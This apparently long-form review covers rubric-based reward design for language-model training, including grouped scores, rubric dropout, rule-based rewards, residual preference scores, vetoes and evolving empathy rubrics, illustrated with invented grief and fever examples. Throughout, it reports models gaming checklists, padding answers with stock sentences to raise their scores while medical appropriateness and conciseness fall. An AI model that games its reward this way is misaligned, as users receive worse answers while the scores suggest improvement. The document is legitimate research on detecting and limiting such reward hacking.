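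The pass rate rose most on items that a stock sentence can satisfy. For safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, it rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. For specific factual statements it rose from 21.1% to 33.7%, and for items that prohibit something, such as inventing eligibility rules, it fell from 59.4% to 53.0%. This fits the argument about easily earned points, but the researchers didn't test it by retraining the model with a different mix of items.

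The judgments made without the rubric were also partly guided. The judges first scored the five named qualities, and they were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Some of their preference for the original model may come from those instructions. But they could weigh the qualities as they liked, and a drop in the factual correctness of a medical answer is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

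### The same items, combined differently

Changing only how the items are combined also changes the result, so missing items aren't the whole explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a model with 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B) that was trained on medical rubrics and given two scores. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics, which resemble the ones used in training. Appropriateness is its score on separate physician-written items that were kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

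Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one test, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model's reply was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' items, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

To limit compensation, the researchers sorted the items into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only if every item in it held. For group k,

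Gₖ = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is 1 if the response meets that requirement and 0 if it doesn't. One failure makes the whole product 0. The reward is then a weighted sum of the groups:

S = Σ WₖGₖ / Σ Wₖ

Here Wₖ is the total weight of the items in group k.

An invented rubric for the feverish baby has five equally weighted items. Three concern urgency: the reply asks the baby's age, explains when a fever is an emergency, and puts this first. The other two concern fluids and clothing. Reply A covers everything except when a fever is an emergency. Reply B covers all three urgency items but leaves out fluids and clothing.

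| | Urgency items passed | Home care items passed | Plain sum | All must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 4/5 = 0.80 | (3 × 0 + 2 × 1)/5 = 0.40 |
| Reply B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3/5 = 0.60 | (3 × 1 + 2 × 0)/5 = 0.60 |

The plain sum ranks A higher, while the grouped score ranks B higher. Grouping also changes how much the model gains from each improvement. Adding the missing explanation to A would raise its plain sum by 0.20 and its grouped score by 0.60. Adding only advice about fluids to B would also raise its plain sum by 0.20 but would leave its grouped score unchanged.

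The researchers trained the 4B model with several rewards, three times each. These are the average results:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Plain sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Plain sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten, with a veto clause | 35.0 | 36.8 |

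Grouping the items without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge read the whole list and give a single score from 1 to 10 recovered nearly 40%. The strict all-must-hold rule may not be essential, since a version that gave partial credit for each rewritten group reached 36.3. In all the better versions, the model can't earn points for one item at a time.

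Length alone doesn't explain these differences. Halving the length limit produced answers averaging 6,800 characters, but the model trained on the rewritten groups scored much better with answers averaging 9,800. Both averages are far above the untrained model's 3,000, and adding material still earned points when it completed another group. That may be why every trained model in the table still scored well below the untrained one on appropriateness.

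An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave all these scores. On a separate set of answers, it agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A judge from another company, GPT-5.6-luna, gave lower scores but ranked the models in almost the same order.

### Style items in chat training

A total can also rise while scores on the items closest to tone get worse. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) sorted the items used in chat training into five groups: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. During training, the total kept rising but the score for communication style stopped improving. Scores on conciseness items, which made up a third of the style group's weight, fell steadily.

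The number of content and style items helps explain this. Suppose a rubric has eight items on content and two on style, all with equal weight. A short reply passes five content items and both style items, for a score of 0.7. A longer one passes seven content items but only one style item, for a score of 0.8. Training on the sum then favors the longer reply, even though it reads worse.

Xia and colleagues instead compared responses on each group of items separately, standardized the results and gave the groups equal weight. In the example, each reply would win one comparison, so they would tie. On a chat benchmark, the untrained model had a win rate of 61.8%. With the plain sum, the win rate peaked at 70.8% and averaged 67.4% late in training. With separate comparisons, it averaged 72.5%, the replies were shorter and conciseness declined less. Averaging the five groups' raw scores gave a win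 rate of 64.8%, lower than the plain sum, because groups whose scores varied widely dominated the average.

Training on the plain sum thus left the chat model better than it started, even after the late decline. The problem was that it lost part of the improvement and some of its conciseness. (Xia and colleagues also tried to fill gaps in the rubric using a model of people's overall preferences.)

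*Rubric Dropout* describes a simpler remedy, which is to randomly leave out about 30% to 50% of the checklist items at each training step. A model that has learned to satisfy "well organized" with a standard bulleted summary then gets no reward for it on the steps that omit that item. All responses to a prompt are still scored on the same remaining items, so they can be compared fairly.

Two judges scored the models during training, the one used to train them and a stronger one. On medical questions, the training judge's score for an 8B model climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then averaged 28.2% late in training. Leaving out half the items slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The stronger judge's late average rose to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions, where the model still lost about 16 points between its peak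 and the end of training.

Leaving out rubric items at random works less well when some items are near-duplicates. If three items express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement 50% of the time, and this worked better in both subjects. Giving more weight to the items that best separated the responses in a group did worse on the medical test than leaving the rubric unchanged.

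### Training on writing rubrics

Writing provides the main counterevidence. The researchers behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained models on rubrics for writing, dialogue and science, then had two LLM judges compare responses from before and after training without seeing any rubric. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the model trained on the plain sum:

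| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 34% | 6% |
| Science | 99% | 10% |
| Dialogue | 76% | 55% |
| Writing | 100% | 99% |

In 300 writing comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro never chose the untrained model's text and GPT-5.6-luna chose it four times. The preference for the trained model was much weaker in dialogue, especially when GPT-5.6-luna was the judge.

Scores on separate tests rose too. This table adds a model that learned by imitating responses that had scored best out of six on their rubrics, and one trained with the rewritten groups:

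| Test | Untrained | Imitation | Plain sum | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 49.2 | 63.9 | 64.6 | 67.1 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 37.7 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 12.9 | 21.6 | 17.3 | 18.6 |

Training on the plain sum clearly helped on all three tests. It did about as well as imitation in writing and worse in chat, so a developer could have obtained most of the benefit by using the rubric only to choose good examples. (Those examples may have come from a stronger writer than the 4B model.)

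The researchers also scored every subject on four general criteria, such as putting the main request first and avoiding unnecessary material. Scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Even in writing, having the judge score the whole list at once gave a result 7.6 points higher than the plain sum, though this was tested in a single training run.

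Nobody has explained why writing improved. The reward may have been harder to raise without better writing, because naming a checklist item without developing it added only 1.3 points, which could be noise. But adding material nobody had asked for still raised the reward by 18.9 points, nearly as much as in medicine. The untrained model also had more room to improve in writing, where it started at 38.9 on the four general criteria, compared with 45.6 to 52.2 in the other subjects.

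### Whether LLM judges can settle the question

Near-unanimity between two judges is good evidence that the trained model's writing differs in ways LLM judges like, but weaker evidence that people would enjoy reading it more. WritingBench and Creative Writing v3 both use LLM judges with written criteria, so a higher score on them means that training on some rubrics helped with others. The comparisons without a rubric avoid that problem, but the judges' instructions emphasized usefulness, relevance, fit to the user's circumstances and unnecessary length, and a dull story can do well on all of these.

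The science results also show how much capable judges can disagree about the same responses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the trained model's more complete answers to be worth their extra length, but GPT-5.6-luna didn't. On short stories, the verdicts of language models from 2023 had no positive correlation with those of experts. Newer models may be better judges of fiction, but their agreement with each other can't show that they are.

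Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, did ask people. They had a language model write a rubric for each writing task in three steps. It proposed 15 to 20 qualities, merged them into 5 to 8, and described several levels of performance for each. These are analytic ratings, not yes-or-no items, but the reward still adds them up:

r = points earned / maximum points

The writing model receives the rubric before it starts writing. It was first trained on the best of five sample responses to each of 15,000 tasks, then trained with the reward on about 4,000 more tasks.

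The 4B model's WritingBench score rose from 0.681 to 0.863, and its score in literature and art rose from 0.64 to 0.84. Its texts didn't grow as much as the medical answers had. On another writing benchmark, their average length went from about 1,600 words to 2,000.

Four experts also scored the texts without knowing which model had written them. The average score they gave rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4B model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for a model twice its size. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on LLM judges being too generous, which was the first of the two problems in the medical experiments.

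The rise in the experts' totals could still depend on gaps in the criteria. The experts used the same criteria, scale and method of combining scores as the LLM judges, and nobody asked them which text they would rather read. Their totals could have risen even if the trained model's prose met every criterion but seemed lifeless.

The experts compared the finished models with the originals, so their scores also don't isolate the effect of training on the sum. On WritingBench, the 4B model had already reached 0.816 after learning from good examples and seeing a rubric, and reinforcement learning added only 0.047, about a quarter of the total gain. Most of the improvement the experts found may therefore have come from the earlier stage.

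The LLM judges disagreed about literary work. WritingBench's own judge rated the 4B model above LongWriter-Zero, a much larger writing model, in literature and art (0.84 against 0.79). Of three other LLM judges, two rated the 4B model lower and one rated the two almost equally. A more direct test would be to show readers pairs of stories written before and after the reinforcement learning stage and ask which they prefer, without giving them a list of criteria.

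## Scoring designs that combine checklists with overall judgments

If a checklist rewards the wrong replies, its developer can keep it and add, for example, an overall rating, an example of a good reply or a rule that certain faults are never acceptable. These additions fix different weaknesses. Comparing two replies with invented scores can show which additions change the ranking.

Someone writes to a chatbot, "My dad died three weeks ago and everyone tells me to be strong. Tonight I found an old voicemail from him and I can't stop playing it." A stock reply would be "I'm so sorry for the loss of your father. Grief can be overwhelming, and what you're feeling is normal. A friend or a grief counselor may be able to help. Stay strong." Another reply would be "You don't have to be strong tonight. Play it as often as you like, but save a copy first, because phone companies sometimes delete old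 messages. What does he say in it?"

A rubric has five equally weighted items: the reply expresses sympathy, names the grief, accepts the user's reaction, suggests someone to turn to, and mentions the father. The stock reply passes all five and scores 1.00. The voicemail reply passes only the items on accepting the user's reaction and mentioning the father, so it scores 0.40, although it is the only reply that takes into account what the user said about being strong.

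### Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI developed an early hybrid scoring design for refusals. The company wanted its models to turn down dangerous requests without scolding people, and to stop refusing harmless ones. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that people given vague instructions for ranking replies fall back on their own preferences. In one experiment, some raters favored replies that listed a US suicide hotline, which didn't help users in other countries.

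The researchers divided the desired behavior into yes-or-no statements called propositions. One is that the reply contains a short apology, and another is that it contains "judgmental language that criticizes the user's request". A language model estimated how likely each proposition was to be true of a reply. The researchers then added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from a general reward model, which had learned from people's judgments of helpfulness:

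total reward = general reward + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is usually the probability that proposition i is true, and its weight wᵢ can be negative.

The weights came from graded examples. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four replies of differing quality. If the request was one to refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and a reply with the forbidden content. The researchers looked for weights that put the better reply in each pair at least one point ahead, by minimizing this error:

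max(0, 1 + total for the worse reply − total for the better reply)

Suppose the general reward model gives the stock reply 2.0 and the voicemail reply 1.6. "Expresses sympathy" has a weight of 0.5, and "tells the user to be strong" has a weight of −1.5. The estimated probabilities are 1.0 and 0.9 for the stock reply, and 0.2 and 0 for the voicemail reply. The totals are then:

stock reply: 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.15

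voicemail reply: 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 1.5 × 0 = 1.70

If the examples rank the voicemail reply higher, the error is 1 + 1.15 − 1.70 = 0.45, so fitting increases the penalty. At a penalty weight of −2, the stock reply's score falls to 0.70 and the error is zero.

Because the researchers' own rules determined the ranking of the examples, the fitted weights put OpenAI's policy into effect. They don't reveal what readers prefer. As a way of enforcing the policy, the method worked well. Human evaluators found:

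| Training | Replies without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| General reward only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Safety examples ranked by people | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| General reward plus propositions | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The evidence on tone is thinner. The style of refusals improved, but the style scores came from the same propositions the researchers used in training. The human evaluators classified replies as refusals or answers and didn't rate their tone. Refusals that called for empathy, such as replies to people asking about ways to harm themselves, did poorly on style at first and improved when the researchers included more such prompts. The method also needs a capable grader. The smallest model judged 44% of the propositions correctly and the largest 94%.

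OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says that such rules can be hard to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, and suggests combining them with human feedback. Lilian Weng, one of the researchers, countered in VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* that people can't follow an instruction to pick the safer reply because "safe is subjective", so developers narrow the instruction until they have the same rules they would give a model. That is plausible for refusals, but narrowing "be kind" in this way for replies to a grieving user could easily produce the five items that the stock reply passes.

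OpenAI used one checklist for each kind of reply, but many later researchers, including Gunjal and colleagues, have language models write a new checklist for every prompt. These checklists can cover almost any subject, but there are too few examples to fit a weight for an item that applies to only one prompt. Some newer designs also replace the general reward model with an LLM judge.

### An overall rating beside the items

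*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward that combines a prompt's rubric score with a judge's rating of the whole reply:

R = (r + αg) / (1 + α)

Here r is the rubric score, g is the overall rating out of 10 divided by 10, and α is the weight of the overall rating. (When a program can check part of the request, such as a length limit, the result of that check enters the average too.) The overall rating is meant to cover what the items miss, including how they affect one another. If a judge gives the stock reply 5 out of 10 and the voicemail reply 9, the results are:

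| Weight of the overall rating (α) | Stock reply | Voicemail reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The voicemail reply wins only if the overall rating counts more than one and a half times as much as the whole rubric. The researchers steadily reduced α during training, so with this rubric the reward could favor the voicemail reply early on and the stock reply later.

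On RewardBench v2, which tests whether a scoring method picks out better responses, the rubric alone scored 77.0, the overall rating alone 80.0, and the two together 84.7. The benchmark has categories such as factuality, mathematics and safety, but none for tone.

The gain in writing was much smaller. The researchers trained the same 7B model with different rewards and tested it on WritingBench:

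| Training reward | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 50.4 |
| Overall rating only | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall rating and program checks | 59.3 |
| Ready-made reward model | 58.7 |

Adding the overall rating to the rubric raised the score by half a point, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs. The ready-made reward model did as well as the combination on writing. On two tests of following precise instructions, it lowered one score by 1.0 point and raised the other by 4.5. People might rank these rewards differently from WritingBench's LLM judge.

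An overall rating can also count the same quality twice. The judge's 5 for the stock reply presumably includes some credit for sympathy, which already has its own item. The rating can also bring back a judge's preference for length. If three more paragraphs of advice raised the stock reply's rating from 5 to 7, its score with α = 2 would be (1 + 1.4) / 3 = 0.80, and it would win again.

### Counting only what the rubric misses

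In October 2026 Xia and colleagues proposed a way to avoid counting qualities twice. Their method uses a reward model's preference score as the overall score, predicts it from the rubric, and keeps only the residual. A reply gets extra credit only if its preference score is higher than its rubric score predicts.

Suppose the two replies belong to a larger group whose rubric and preference scores are standardized and correlate at 0.6. The predicted preference score is then 0.6 times the rubric score. The residual is the actual preference score minus the predicted one, and dividing it by √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 puts it on the same scale as the other scores.

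| | Stock reply | Voicemail reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | +1.50 | −1.00 |
| Preference score | −0.10 | +1.00 |
| Preference predicted from the rubric | +0.90 | −0.60 |
| Residual | −1.00 / 0.8 = −1.25 | +1.60 / 0.8 = +2.00 |
| Average of rubric and preference | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Average of rubric and residual | 0.125 | 0.50 |

The stock reply scores higher under the plain average, but the voicemail reply scores higher when the residual is included. Xia and colleagues do the same with up to five groups of rubric items at once and also remove the overlap between the groups.

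They tested the method on general chat. Average win rates late in training were 67.4% with the rubric alone, 77.1% with the preference score alone, 78.1% with their sum and 79.6% with the residual method. Most of the improvement over the rubric therefore came from using overall preferences. Removing the overlap raised the win rate by about 1.5 points compared with the sum.

Some of that 1.5 may come from a change in weights. In the example, averaging the rubric score with the residual is equivalent to giving the preference score five times the weight of the rubric score. Trying a range of weights in the plain sum would show whether removing the overlap helps by itself.

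The residual might reflect warmth, formatting or length, and reward models often favor the last two. To find out what the rubric lacks, someone has to read the replies with unusually high or low residuals and work out what they have in common. Xia and colleagues did this for communication style: they traced a falling residual back to training examples and found that the replies had become padded and hard to read. They didn't test whether adding the preference residual improves tone, and the method can't be used in a field without a good preference model.

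### One score for the whole list

A developer can also show the judge every checklist item and ask for a single score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and they call the usual weighted sum explicit aggregation. Unlike fixed weights, implicit aggregation lets the judge treat an item as unimportant in a particular case or detect that two items conflict.

This helps less if the list is incomplete. Gunjal and colleagues instruct the judge to base the mark on how well the response satisfies the rubric. A judge who follows that instruction might give the stock reply 9 and the voicemail reply 6. The gap would be smaller than before, but the stock reply would still rank higher.

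In medicine and science, implicit aggregation, where a judge gives one score for the whole checklist, produced the best results overall. Models trained with it scored up to 31% higher (in relative terms) on HealthBench than models trained on a judge's overall score without a rubric, and up to 7% higher on a science test. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed sums easier to control but sometimes brittle. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found that a single score for the whole list harmed medical answers less than a plain sum did and, in a single run, gave better results on writing.

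Labeling items by importance, with terms such as "essential", made little difference. In one comparison, training without the labels gave a HealthBench score of 38.8%, against 37.2% with them. The rubric helped most when the judge was weak. With a 7B judge it raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7%, but with a 14B judge from the same family the difference was only 0.1 points.

The main drawback is that a single mark doesn't show which requirement a response failed. Reading the whole list at once may also strengthen the halo effect.

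A judge can also score the parts separately before giving an overall rating, as Kahneman's army interviewers did, to learn the relevant facts before forming an impression. The evidence for this is mixed. In the army's trial, the overall rating worked as well as the sum of the separate scores. But filling in a checklist first didn't make surgeons' global ratings more reliable, and it helped Furuhashi and colleagues' language models only when they chose between two responses.

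Scoring the parts first can also bias the overall rating. A judge who has just ticked five boxes for the stock reply may give it 7 instead of 5, which would raise its combined score (with α = 1) from 0.75 to 0.85. No study seems to have directly tested this order of scoring on the tone or style of chatbot replies.

### Reference responses and graded examples

A reference response, a good answer to the same prompt, can help the rubric writer find items they would be unlikely to think of without an example. Suppose an experienced counselor answers the grieving user like this: "I'm so sorry. You don't have to be strong right now. Of course you keep playing it, because it's his voice. Would you like to tell me about him?"

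A rubric based on this answer might require a reply to express sympathy, relieve the pressure to be strong, accept the user's reaction and invite the user to talk about the father. The stock reply passes the first and third items and scores 0.50. The voicemail reply passes the last three and scores 0.75, but it gets no credit for the advice to save a copy, perhaps its most useful sentence, because the counselor didn't think of it.

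The judge can also compare each response directly with the reference and score it from 1 to 10. This may penalize good answers that differ from the reference even more, since anything original can look like a departure from it. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two uses by training models on HealthBench prompts. In the three rows with rubrics, the judge gave one mark for the whole list:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
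|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Overall score, compared with a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer was most useful for writing the rubric. Comparing responses directly with the reference worked no better than using a rubric written without one. However, HealthBench itself scores answers with rubrics, so it may favor models trained on rubrics.

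Gunjal and colleagues also tested judges on 3,027 pairs of medical answers. Each pair had a good answer and a version that a language model had deliberately made worse, for example by adding an error, removing a warning or making the tone more dismissive. Judges of every size recognized the better answer more often with a rubric, especially one written from a reference. But the results combine all types of damage, so they don't show how well the judges noticed a dismissive tone.

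A judge given several graded examples is less likely to treat one answer as the ideal. The Belgian raters who compared children's texts with five benchmarks gave consistent scores, though these tended to bunch toward the middle. Mu and colleagues used graded replies to fit weights, and found that about 300 prompts for each kind of reply, with four examples per prompt, were enough for a low error rate. That is about 1,200 graded replies for each of the three kinds (ordinary answers and two kinds of refusal), or 3,600 in total.

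A model could write the graded examples for refusals because a written policy defined a good refusal. Examples that teach what readers like in condolences would need grades from people, and probably separate sets for text messages, letters and chats. There is also no direct evidence that graded examples improve the scoring of a chatbot's tone.

### Vetoes

A veto item reduces the whole score to zero if a response fails it, so points elsewhere can't compensate. It is a simpler relative of the all-must-hold groups used in medical training, where one failure cancels only the group's points. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, define the reward as:

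reward = share of all items passed × v₁ × v₂ × … × vₘ

Each v is 1 if the response passes that veto item and 0 if it doesn't. If "doesn't tell the user to be strong" is added to the grief rubric as a veto item, the stock reply scores 5/6 × 0 = 0 and the voicemail reply scores 3/6 × 1 = 0.50.

Li and colleagues add vetoes during training, as the model finds ways to exploit the rubric. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer to each prompt, and two other models have to approve it. At each training step, a judge compares the reference with the highest-scoring response and checks whether that response actually satisfies the items it passed. If the response has exploited an item, the judge rewrites the item or adds a veto against the trick. Otherwise, the judge identifies the most important difference in quality between the two answers and uses it to add or sharpen an item. That difference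 can favor the response, so the reference doesn't limit the quality that the rubric can reward.

The method did better than fixed rubrics on three tests of chat and instruction following, none of which measures tone separately. It was also the only method tested whose win rate against the reference answers kept rising throughout 300 training steps. Li and colleagues note that vetoes had worked in earlier projects too, including *Rubric Anchors* (2025).

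With a veto, one mistake by the judge can erase a good reply's score. If a rubric has ten veto items and the judge wrongly fails a good reply on each of them 3% of the time, independently, only 0.97¹⁰ = 74% of good replies keep their score. Vetoes can also stop a model from learning, because if every response in a group breaks the rule, they all score zero and the training method has no better response to reinforce. And a veto can exclude only faults that someone, or some judge, has named. A rule against telling the user to be strong is easy to state, but deciding whether a reply sounds like a form letter requires another overall judgment.

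In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) limit how much high scores on some items can make up for low scores on others. They do this without vetoes, by training on one group of items at a time, such as accuracy and then communication quality. While the model trains on accuracy, it gets no reward for being more complete. This method raised a 4B model's HealthBench score from 0.690 to 0.716, but the result depended on the order of the groups.

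### Priorities that change during a conversation

The grieving user may want comfort now and help with the funeral bill tomorrow. A fixed rubric gives comfort and practical help the same weights on both days. For Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, a language model reads the conversation before each reply and writes a new rubric for that reply. (Their system is also called CARE but has no connection with Li and colleagues' method.)

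The rubric always covers cognitive empathy (understanding and clarifying the person's situation), affective empathy (recognizing and accepting their feelings) and proactive empathy (helping them move forward). The model chooses the weights and writes specific criteria for each kind.

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a parent blames himself or herself for a son's withdrawal, and the weights are 0.30 for cognitive, 0.45 for affective and 0.25 for proactive empathy. In another, someone has a leaking pipe and an unhelpful brother, and the weights are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. With invented scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 for the stock reply and 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 for the voicemail reply, the totals are:

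| Weights | Stock reply | Voicemail reply |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings first | 0.15 + 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.48 | 0.18 + 0.405 + 0.125 = 0.71 |
| Practical help first | 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.52 | 0.18 + 0.225 + 0.225 = 0.63 |

The rubric writer learned its priorities in two stages. It first imitated about 1,500 rubrics based on existing support conversations. It then trained on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared, and received a reward when its rubric scored the preferred reply higher. After the second stage, it prioritized feelings early in a conversation and understanding from about the eighth turn.

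It still predicts people's choices only moderately well. On 166 new pairs, its rubrics scored the preferred reply higher 59.4% of the time, up from 47.6% before the second stage. They scored it lower 29.1% of the time, and the rest were ties.

Both the weights and the criteria seem to matter. A chatbot trained with the full method scored 91.4 on SentientBench, where a language model plays a person in distress. It scored 64.2 when trained with equal weights, and 41.6 when the weights changed each turn but the six criteria stayed the same.

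This design also has the most direct human evidence on empathy. Fifteen people with backgrounds in psychology read 50 conversations and chose among three replies without knowing which system had written them. Excluding ties, they chose the new system's reply 51.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for RLVER, the training method it was built on, and 23.9% for MICA, another method. The raters weren't the people seeking support. The test also didn't include a version with a fixed rubric, so it can't show how much the changing priorities contributed.

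The scores for warmth went the other way. Huang and colleagues also replaced MICA's reward with their own and had three LLM judges score both versions on EQBench3, a test of emotional intelligence:

| Judge | Overall: MICA | Overall: new rubrics | Warmth: MICA | Warmth: new rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 57.5 | 11.2 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.9 | 58.8 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.1 | 37.6 | 10.6 | 8.2 |

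Every judge scored the chatbot higher overall but lower for warmth. All three judges also scored the version that people preferred in the blind comparison lower for warmth than RLVER, though for two of them the difference was small. When Huang and colleagues trained newer and mostly larger models, warmth rose slightly along with the overall score, so the loss of warmth isn't inevitable.

Huang and colleagues think their method improves the substance and practicality of support more than its surface style. Their definition of affective empathy also discourages exaggerated or formulaic displays, and a judge may count some of those displays as warmth. If so, many readers could find a reply with a lower warmth score better. Asking the fifteen raters which reply felt warmest, as well as which they preferred, would have helped settle this.
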